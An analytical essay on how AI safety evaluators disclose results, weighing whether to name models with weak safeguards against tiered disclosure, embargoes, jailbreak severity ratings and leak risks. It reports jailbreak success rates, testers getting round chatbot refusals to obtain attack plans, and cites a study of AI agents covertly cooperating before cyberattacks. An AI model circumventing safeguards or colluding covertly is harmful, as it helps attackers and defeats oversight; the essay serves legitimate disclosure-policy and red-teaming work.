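*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggested that developers could limit competition by telling one another only when a model had passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. They could set the thresholds high to avoid sharing detailed scores, and wait until release to share more. Dangerous capabilities often go together with general ability, so a developer that saw a rival's detailed results might realise it was falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up.

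The proposal was therefore not meant to hide weak safeguards from attackers, and it may hide them poorly. If the limit for weapons requests is 10%, a public report would say that Ash, Birch and Elm passed and Cedar failed. It would leave out only Cedar's figure of 40%, which an attacker does not need. If the limit is 4%, three models fail, and an attacker who picks one of them at random has a one in three chance of choosing Cedar.

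If a publisher names only the models that pass, readers who know which models were tested can work out which ones failed. Letting developers apply privately for a certificate hides failures better, because a model without one may not have been tested. Customers can still identify safer models, while attackers have to search a much longer list of possibly weak ones. This protection would shrink as more developers earned the certificate, because the remaining models would stand out.

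Thresholds also exaggerate small differences. On a test of 24 prompts with a 10% limit, a model passes if it fails no more than two prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 9% would pass about 63% of the time, and one with a true rate of 11% about 50%. If one passed and the other failed, the difference would be largely luck, but customers would see one as safe and the other as unsafe. Developers also have little reason to improve a model further once it has passed.

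Even without details, a report that a model has crossed a capability threshold may reveal the most sensitive fact, which is that the capability is possible. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results showing a new offensive technology could encourage investment in weapons programmes. They compared this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was supposedly that it was possible.

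### The MLCommons decision

In October 2026 Maple and colleagues gave an unusually full account of how they chose between these methods. They had tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, on eleven hazards from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. They published each named model's overall grade and how much its rate of safe responses changed under jailbreaks. They averaged the results for each hazard and each broad type of jailbreak over all eight models. They withheld the jailbreaks themselves and kept the full evidence for authorised reviewers.

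On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 3.65% of plain weapons requests and 17.85% of jailbroken ones. The second figure could come from eight models that each fail about 18% of the time, or from one model that always fails and seven that fail about 6% of the time. A regulator would want to respond very differently to these two situations, but couldn't tell them apart from the average alone.

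The pooled results may still help attackers, because the researchers published average success rates for each type of jailbreak, ranging from 12% to 35.7%. Someone who already has an open-weight model may find it more useful to know which broad approach works best than which model is weakest.

Maple and colleagues advised caution partly because a publisher cannot take back any result once it is out. A publisher that withholds a result can still release it later, although customers may use an unsafe model in the meantime. Permanence matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose rankings go out of date sooner.

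The other reason was that they judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the harm they typically expected. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. They also asked whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information more than materials.

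Judging by the worst case guards against rare disasters, but it doesn't measure how much publication would raise the chance of one. If naming the model with the weakest safeguards on weapons raised the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in ten million, the expected toll would be 0.01 deaths, and even a small improvement in safeguards could outweigh it. If the increase were one in ten thousand, the expected toll would be ten deaths. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between these numbers, and that uncertainty is probably the best argument for looking at the worst case.

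Maple and colleagues made different plans for the two hazards they examined most closely. They expect to keep publishing only pooled results for weapons, because the worst outcomes of an attack are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Child sexual exploitation was the only hazard whose content had no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that named results would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse, so the researchers expect to publish them in future releases.

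The severity of the harm does not fully explain this difference. A model that produces abusive text has already done some of the harm, whereas weapons instructions are useless without materials and skill, so an offender could exploit a named weakness in child safety more directly. The plans make more sense given who would use the results. Many organisations work on child protection, and briefing them all in private would be hard. Fewer developers and government agencies can act on a weapons result, and a publisher can contact them directly.

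Pooling the weapons results probably protects less for these open models than it would for closed ones, because a skilled attacker who can remove refusals has little reason to care which of the eight refuses most. Gray Swan's tracker also names models in its results on chemical and biological weapons. Pooling most affects people who would use a model without modifying it and have not seen the other comparisons.

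Developers can also limit which models a report names by withholding consent. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice, but they could block publication only if a model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons left closed models out of this release, partly because their terms of service may prohibit this kind of testing. If developers of closed models could see their scores and then refuse publication, the models with the worst results would tend to be missing from the table, and the industry would look safer than it is.

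### Why named results need margins of error

Maple and colleagues also adopted a member organisation's suggestion that results for a particular hazard should name models only if they include margins of error, because anyone who publishes results this sensitive has an obligation to be accurate. Their first release could not meet this condition, so they pooled the results for all eleven hazards, including those where they saw less danger in naming models.

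One problem was the number of prompts, since the benchmark had only 24 original prompts for each hazard. Suppose a model fails on 20% of them. If the prompts are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.16, or 16 percentage points either way.

The model's true failure rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. More prompts would narrow the range, but only slowly:

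| Independent prompts | 95% margin at a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 16.0 points |
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 264 | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |

The difference between two models' scores is even less certain than either score. If one model fails on 20% of 24 prompts and another on 35%, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the second model might not be weaker.

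A ranking makes the problem worse because it draws attention to the highest and lowest scores. If eight models all had a true failure rate of 20%, their highest and lowest measured rates on 24 prompts would still differ by about 23 percentage points on average. The last-place model would typically have a measured rate of about 32%, and its developer would be blamed for a difference caused by chance.

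Each model's score is based on little data. Eight models with 24 plain prompts each give 192 responses, so a pooled average of 3.65% on weapons means only seven responses were unsafe. One more unsafe response would raise a single model's score by 4.2 percentage points, which is more than the average.

The researchers collected more responses under jailbreaks because they reused the same prompts with different jailbreaks. If they used all eleven on every prompt, each model faced 264 requests per hazard, and the margin of error would be 4.8 points if the responses were independent. But a model that refuses one version of a prompt is more likely to refuse another. If responses to two versions of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 264 requests would give about as much precision as 66 independent ones, and the margin would be about 10 points.

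More prompts would not correct mistakes in marking. Maple and colleagues compared their marking software with human judgements of 859 responses. The software wrongly passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second error rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the average failure rate under jailbreaks would then be at least 37.9%, and the reported average was 18.65%. The responses that people marked were probably harder to judge than most, so the size of the error for any particular model is unknown.

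Marking errors can change the ranking if they affect some models more than others. Suppose two models both fail 10% of the time, and the software catches every failure. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe responses and 15% of the second's, their measured failure rates will be 14.5% and 23.5%. The software gave only yes-or-no judgements without confidence scores, so any margin of error the researchers calculated would have covered random variation in the sample but not these marking errors.

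The overall grades are more reliable because they combine all 264 original prompts, and because a small error rarely moves a model into a different grade. After running the tests, the researchers noticed that they had used one of the eight models to help write one of the jailbreaks, which may have made that model look weaker than it was. They calculated that leaving out the jailbreak would not change the model's grade, though it might well have changed the model's place in a ranking.

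An inaccurate ranking might lead an attacker to start with the wrong model, but the attacker can then try another. A developer wrongly ranked last, however, may lose contracts, and its customers may switch to a product that is actually weaker.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested whether popular AI platforms would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, named the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but reported their results under the labels Platforms A to D instead of their names. All four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours. Each platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the testers got round these safeguards with common techniques.

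Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that the GAO chose the four most used platforms as of April, then randomly assigned each one a letter and one of two scenarios, involving either explosives or the electrical grid. The investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The GAO withheld specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse of its work, but shared its findings with the companies on request.

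The letters hide very little from an attacker choosing a platform. The report had already disclosed that all four models had produced a usable plan, so the attacker could pick any of them with some confidence. The results gave no sign that any of the four was strong, so a ranking would have saved little searching. Attackers probably learned more from the list of names than the letters kept from them.

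The letters conceal which two of the four platforms produced the explosives plans, so a reader who guesses has a one in six chance of getting both right. This is weak protection, because GAO did not test the other two platforms on explosives and had no evidence that they would have refused. The letters also conceal which platforms gave the more specific plans. Knowing this could matter to an attacker, though a single run is poor evidence that one platform would be consistently more helpful than another.

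A better reason for using letters is that they discouraged readers from treating the results as a ranking. If the agency had named the models, news stories might have reported that one company's product was more dangerous than another's, when the difference could have come from the scenario or from chance. ABC News reported a different reason, but this one would have justified the letters even if they gave no protection against attackers.

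Describing what a product did can make it easier to identify, even if a report labels it with a random letter. ABC News mentioned that the platforms in the electrical grid scenario had generated a map and an image. Chatbots differ in their ability to generate images, so someone who knew the four products well might be able to rule out some matches between letters and products.

Identifying the models only by letter made it harder for the public to hold any one company to account. All four companies told the agency that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, but readers cannot compare a company's improvements with the weaknesses investigators found in its product. A company whose safeguards were relatively hard to get round would also have received no credit.

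Some results that named individual chatbots were already public on a similar subject. The tests by CCDH and CNN included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not Grok. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of 12% across all the chatbots. The researchers posed as teenagers, so their results are only a rough guide to how each platform would respond to a persistent adult using jailbreaks.

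The main finding of the covert tests, according to GAO, was that all four of the most popular platforms could turn existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This finding did not depend on comparing the platforms. It was probably enough for lawmakers, but it gave customers almost no help in choosing between the four products.

### How British and American government testers name models

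The UK AI Security Institute has usually avoided naming models when it reports on safeguards. In May 2024 it published results for five models, identified only by colours, and said that all were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In its December 2025 trends report, it said that breaking the biological safeguards took 10 minutes on one unnamed system and more than seven hours on another. Readers learned that much stronger safeguards were possible, but not which developer had built them.

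The institute is more open about what models can do. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published reports on their joint tests of two named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also published comparisons of safeguards that name the models. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In 2026 CAISI published its results for GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model.

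CAISI's and the British institute's practices may differ partly because they get access to models in different ways. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models and test them without permission. The British institute needs developers' cooperation to test closed models before release, and a developer it embarrassed might stop cooperating. CAISI also has voluntary agreements with American developers, and its headline comparison combined their models' results into one figure but reported DeepSeek's separately.

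Politics also influences which models a government names. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The difference between 94% and 8% is far too large to be sampling error, but readers could reasonably ask whether CAISI would have publicised an American developer's failure as prominently.

Attackers probably gained little from this result because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The British institute's experts broke a closed system in 10 minutes, and naming that system while people could still use it would have helped attackers more. Once the developer had repaired or withdrawn it, naming it would have helped them much less and let customers see whose safeguards had improved.

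## Giving different readers different levels of detail

Customers, regulators and security researchers need different information from an evaluation. With tiered disclosure, a publisher can give each group a different level of detail. A regulator might learn that the invented model Cedar answers 40% of weapons requests, while the public learns only that one of the four models did badly. The publisher then has to decide which results are sensitive and whom to trust with them.

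### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers. The Forum is an industry body whose members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tiers came out of expert discussions and reflect the member companies' early thinking.

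| Tier | Readers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, scores on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers, outside organisations that help with sharing | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability |
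| Private | People responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test questions |

Suppose researchers run a trial to see whether a model helps novices with virology. Their public report could describe the type of trial, the participants' experience and how well each group did. It could also include a sample question with the name of the virus removed. Trusted readers would also see the attack the researchers had in mind and their detailed interpretation of the results. If the researchers found a prompt that reliably defeated the model's safeguards, only the developer and a few others would see it.

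The Forum's cautious default is to share information with a wider group only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. For several categories, including model names and main findings, it made the level of sharing depend on the results. If a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall level of risk. Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need evidence to check the claim and the results contain less that anyone could misuse.

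The experts disagreed about how much to reveal about the techniques testers use to draw out a model's ability. Many wanted to publish them, since a low score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. Others worried that the techniques would help people misuse the model. The Forum put the techniques in the middle tier, but suggested that a public report could still give the testers' hours or general approach.

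These tiers cover only biology. The Forum expected to revise them as models and evaluations changed, but in September 2026 its *Publications* page still listed only the original version.

### When the tiers allow a report to name a model

The Frontier Model Forum's advice on model names is harder to follow. It says public reports should specify which models the researchers tested, so that others can interpret the results or repeat the study. But reports should not draw "undue attention" to especially vulnerable models, such as those that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. The Forum recommends naming a model if the results offer no insight that could significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already public. It accepts that naming a public model may be hazardous, but argues that doing so gives outside security experts a chance to reduce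 the problem.

According to a later passage, however, the report should not name a model if the results show that it has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. This passage makes no exception for public models.

| | No serious weakness | Serious exploitable weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model not yet public | Name it | Withhold the name |
| Model already public | Name it | One passage recommends naming it, and another recommends withholding the name |

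The conflict arises when a public model has a serious weakness, which is the case that matters most for a ranking. Attackers can ordinarily use only public models, and they would hope to find one with a serious weakness.

Withholding the name at first and releasing it later could reconcile the two passages. The Forum says elsewhere that findings about an exploitable weakness should stay private until the developer has fixed it or a preset period, such as 12 months, has passed. This works reasonably well for closed models. For open-weight models, only the time limit would apply. Downloaded copies would be just as weak after 12 months, but stronger open-weight models would probably be available by then, making the name less useful to an attacker.

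Another way is to publish a model's name but not the method of attack. The Forum keeps weaknesses private mainly because details of how to exploit a specific model could help attackers, and a refusal score contains no such details. However, the Forum seems to want more secrecy than this, since its middle tier includes even the finding that some unnamed model is exploitable, with no mention of the method. If the GAO had applied that standard to its covert tests, it could not have told the public that all four platforms had produced feasible attack plans.

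The advice about undue attention has a more limited effect. The Forum also wants researchers to report results from public benchmarks in full, and anyone can sort a table of named scores to find the weakest model. Listing the models alphabetically, or leaving the weakest one out of the press release, might prevent a headline that gives somebody the idea of trying that model, but it would not slow down an attacker who was already looking for one.

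### Whether to restrict the name or the method

FAR.AI named the weakest models on its leaderboard but restricted access to the methods. It also deliberately left some attacks out of its tests, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm and colleagues removed operational details about successful jailbreaks from their public report. Before releasing it, they gave the companies an unredacted version so they could correct factual errors and improve their security. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

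SecureBio and Gray Swan also name models but restrict access to their test questions. Under the Forum's stricter passage, the public would not learn the name of a seriously weak model.

A publisher that can keep only one of two things secret, the name of a vulnerable model or the method of attacking it, should usually withhold the method. An attacker needs both to misuse a model with safeguards. If a working jailbreak is public but the model's name is secret, the attacker could send eight harmful requests to each of four leading models, 32 in all, and see where the jailbreak works. If the name is public but the jailbreak is secret, the attacker has to develop one, which by FAR.AI's higher estimates would cost $102 to $206 on the weakest model. Neither approach is expensive, but developing a jailbreak takes more skill and involves many more suspicious requests that the model's developer could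 notice.

This reasoning does not apply to a model that answers harmful requests made in plain words, because the publisher has no method to withhold. The publisher can withhold only the model's name, which protects an obscure model more than a famous one.

### The Forum's own sharing network

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about serious AI risks. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Companies may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.

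Shevlane and colleagues raised the worry that a developer who sees a rival's detailed results might cut corners to catch up. The limits on use partly address this. A company can promise not to use a rival's results to plan its own products, but its managers would find it hard to forget they were behind.

In May 2026, the network was much narrower than the middle tier in the Forum's proposal. Only the six member companies took part, though the Forum planned to include more developers and was still exploring how to share information with governments. The developer of the weakest model in FAR.AI's tests was not a member, so a warning shared only within the network would not have reached the company with the most to fix, although FAR.AI contacted that company directly. The Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to concrete safety improvements, but gave no figures showing how large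 they were.

### Embargoes and a clearinghouse

An embargo delays publication to give the developer time to fix a weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the traditional practice in software security, where researchers kept a flaw secret for a few months before publishing it. In the meantime, they could privately warn other affected companies.

AI developers often ask for much more secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

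Anthropic set up a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attributed the difference to outside pressure, since the programme followed the US government's action over Fable 5. Biological misuse could be at least as harmful, so severity does not explain the stricter rules for reporting biological jailbreaks.

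They proposed that agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is repaired or a set period ends. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected developers. A publisher could then name a model that had been easy to break without revealing how anyone broke it.

An embargo that ends only when the developer repairs the weakness lets a slow developer postpone bad publicity by doing nothing. A deadline avoids this problem, but it has to be fairly short. Many models are their company's leading product for less than the 12 months the Forum gives as an example. Claude Fable 5 had a successor within three months, so a customer who learned about a weakness in it a year after testers found it would be reading about an old model.

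Barton-Cooper and Gleave's longer-term proposal was an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would do four things:

- Take in reports from users and researchers all year round, after checking who they are.
- Grade each jailbreak by a standard scale, with help from specialists who can judge the model's answers.
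- Notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo.
- Pay and credit the finder after the embargo, and publish statistics on how often each model was broken, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the repairs took.

The statistics would in effect be a ranking, because they would compare named models. Attackers would see the ranking only after developers had time to respond, and slow repairs would publicly count against a company. *FLARE-AI*, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI weaknesses to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers do not have to respond.

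Ranking models by number of reports could be misleading, however. Suppose researchers spend 10,000 hours testing one model and report 40 jailbreaks, then spend 1,000 hours on another and report 10. The first model has four times as many reports, but researchers broke the second 2.5 times as often per hour. Popular models and developers who pay well for reports would tend to look worst. Tests like FAR.AI's avoid this by running the same attacks on every model.

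### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A severity rating lets a publisher warn people about a weakness without describing it. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broad they are and how easy they are to use. The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

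These factors are similar to three of the four in an earlier draft that Anthropic published for cyberattacks. The draft rates findings on five levels, from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors add up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and discoverability, which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. They can then raise the level if the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

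Anthropic measures capability gain against what attackers can already do, so the same behaviour can get different ratings at different times. Its hypothetical example is a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects it. Similarly, a jailbreak of one company's model might get a low rating because a rival's model already gives the same help, in which case the rating would not be evidence that the first company's safeguards are good.

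A jailbreak technique gets the full discoverability score if it is already public and 0 if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. Publishing it could therefore raise its severity rating even though the model had not changed. A publisher that relied on the rating from when the technique was confidential would underestimate the effect of publication. It would do better to calculate the rating as if the technique were already public.

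### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

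New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows redactions for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to report to the EU's AI Office on their most advanced models, and to publish a summary when one is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary can leave out details that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, so the regulator routinely receives more than the public. Under the Californian law, by contrast, the developer keeps the unredacted report.

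None of these rules requires a ranking or a common test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that new laws increasingly base reporting duties on frameworks that developers wrote themselves. Two developers could therefore both obey the law but publish results that nobody can compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) had observed that developers generally reported a narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety tests, so it ran the same five benchmarks on 24 named models.

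The laws do not stop independent testers from naming weak models, but they give customers no other way to find out which models are weak. A developer could also try to justify redacting an embarrassing score by presenting it as a risk to public safety. California requires developers to explain redactions, which makes this somewhat harder, especially if an official later asks to see the full text.

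### Rules that developers wrote for themselves

Every member of the Forum had a commercial interest in its tiers, because the rule that hides dangerous weaknesses from attackers also hides embarrassing ones from customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described similar conflicts of interest in how developers handle jailbreak reports. Developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and benefit from calling a jailbreak minor. They may also worry that acknowledging a report would create evidence for a lawsuit.

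Industry control may grow. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

The problem with the Forum's tiers is that the company that failed a test also decides whether the failure is too dangerous to publish. The Forum's members do know a lot about the hazards, and the definition of a dangerous result might be reasonable. A developer that followed the tiers would also make some uncomfortable disclosures, including its full results on public benchmarks and the limits of its studies.

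An independent decision-maker would help more than a better definition. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested that outside experts should hear appeals against a developer's grading. If the developer overruled the experts, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and published statistics would include it. The public could then see how often a company overruled the experts without learning about any particular jailbreak.

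Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. FAR.AI tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, whose model was one of the two on FAR.AI's leaderboard that withstood the attacks. There is no sign that this affected the results, and all four models faced the same jailbreaks. But readers should know about such ties, and other researchers can use the unredacted report to check the work.

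### Choosing whom to trust

The Forum's middle tier includes "trusted members of the research community", but the Forum did not explain how to recognise them. FAR.AI offers its full report to "established" security researchers. A researcher at a well-known university would probably qualify, while a talented newcomer might not. If only a few insiders can read the evidence, others have to take their word for it. Kaiyom and colleagues raised this concern about pre-release tests that outside groups ran for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the wider research community could not corroborate the results.

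Neither list of trusted readers includes customers. A hospital choosing a chatbot has a strong reason to want to know which models are weak, but there are far too many customers to brief confidentially. Under FAR.AI's approach, they would still learn the names. Under the Forum's stricter passage, they might have to wait until the developer has repaired the model or the embargo has ended.

Governments are an obvious choice to receive more detail, but a developer that tells a regulator about a weakness can face consequences. The Frontier Model Forum warned that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers formal reporting duties. If a regulator promised never to act on what it learned, companies would tell it more, but it could do less with the information. The Forum's solution is to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports of serious incidents.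 This seems sensible for early signs of trouble, though it leaves developers some room to classify a serious weakness as an early sign.

Deciding what each reader needs may be easier than deciding how far to trust them. An official who buys software needs the models' names and scores. Someone checking whether FAR.AI's software marked answers correctly needs a sample of the answers, but not the jailbreaks. Only the developer's engineers are likely to need everything.

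The EU Code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models but doesn't say what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests and read the replies, which might be enough for a minor update. At the highest, they can examine and modify the model's internal workings, which might be justified when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones. A publisher could similarly define levels of access to results and announce which readers qualify for each.

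### The risk of leaks

Sharing a secret more widely makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation that receives a restricted report has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then:

| Organisations with the report | Within a year | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 11.7% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 39.1% |

The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern would be similar at other rates. Six companies can keep a secret far more easily than 200 researchers and officials can. A short embargo also helps a lot, because a leak does much less harm once the developer has fixed the weakness.

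Charnock and colleagues considered leaks by outside evaluators unlikely but listed several ways they could happen. An evaluator could misuse information about how to get past safeguards, or someone could steal it. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Remedies used in other industries include encrypted files, records of who opened them, accounts that expire, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. These take staff time, which may be a burden for a small nonprofit.

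Even the private tier may be vulnerable to government hackers. In December 2026, the Financial Times described Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as highly vulnerable to them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. The companies' security was at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

A government that broke into a developer's systems would gain little from learning the name of a weak public model, because it could easily test the models itself. It would gain more from working jailbreaks or results for an unreleased model. So the possibility of leaks is a stronger reason to limit who sees the methods than to limit who sees the names. The possibility of leaks is a weak argument for publishing everything immediately, because if restricted information leaks after two months, the developer has still had two months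 to make repairs.

### What a missing name reveals

A publisher can give away a secret by keeping it. Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 models, of which 10% are especially weak. It withholds the names of all 100 weak models, and of 5% of the other 900 for unrelated reasons, such as doubts about the data. That leaves 145 models without published results, of which 100 are weak:

100 ÷ (100 + 45) ≈ 0.69

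An attacker who knows which models the organisation tested can notice that one is missing from the results and conclude that it has about a 69% chance of being especially weak, up from 10% before publication. The attacker can also rule out the 855 models named in the results.

The signal becomes weaker if the publisher withholds more of the safer models' names, but customers then learn less:

| Share of other models whose names the publisher withholds | Chance that an unnamed model is weak | Share of all models left unnamed |
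|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 5% | 69% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 36% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

Even if the publisher hides half of the good results, an unnamed model is nearly twice as likely to be weak as a model chosen at random. This signal disappears completely only when the publisher names no models. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* removed the model names from every result.

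Developers can also undo the publisher's efforts, because those with good results have a reason to announce them, as Reflection did with its BioTIER score. If 40 of the 45 safer models without published results belong to developers who announce their scores, only five remain, and the chance that a model with an unexplained gap is weak rises to 95% (100 ÷ 105). Even honest announcements therefore help an attacker by shortening the list.

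Fixing the rule for withholding names before testing begins helps only if the rule doesn't depend on the results. If the rule is "We will withhold the name of any model with a serious weakness", a missing name still reveals a serious weakness. The Forum's tiers have this problem because how they treat names depends on what the researchers find. The amount of detail can also reveal results. If developers publish a lot about models that lack a dangerous capability and only an overall risk level for the others, readers can guess that a model with a short report has the capability. A redaction could have the same effect if the developer cites public safety as the reason.

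A better rule would treat all the models in a test alike. The publisher could announce in advance that it will name every model, that it will name none in a particular field, or that it will release all the names 90 days after warning the developers. Under the 90-day rule, readers couldn't infer anything about a model's result just because its name was missing during the embargo. But developers with strong safeguards would have to wait for credit, and customers for advice.

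The rule is hardest to keep when a developer has not repaired a serious weakness by the deadline. If the publisher leaves out only that model, readers will know why. The publisher could delay all the results instead. Readers might guess that one model has an unrepaired weakness, but with four models in the test, they would have only a one in four chance of picking the right one. The publisher would also need to set a final date, or one slow developer could block the results indefinitely.

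Readers can check whether a publisher followed its rule only if the rule is public. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but did not release it. Security may justify keeping parts of such a framework secret. But the rule for which models to name contains nothing an attacker could use, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether officials left out a model because of a general policy or because of what they found.
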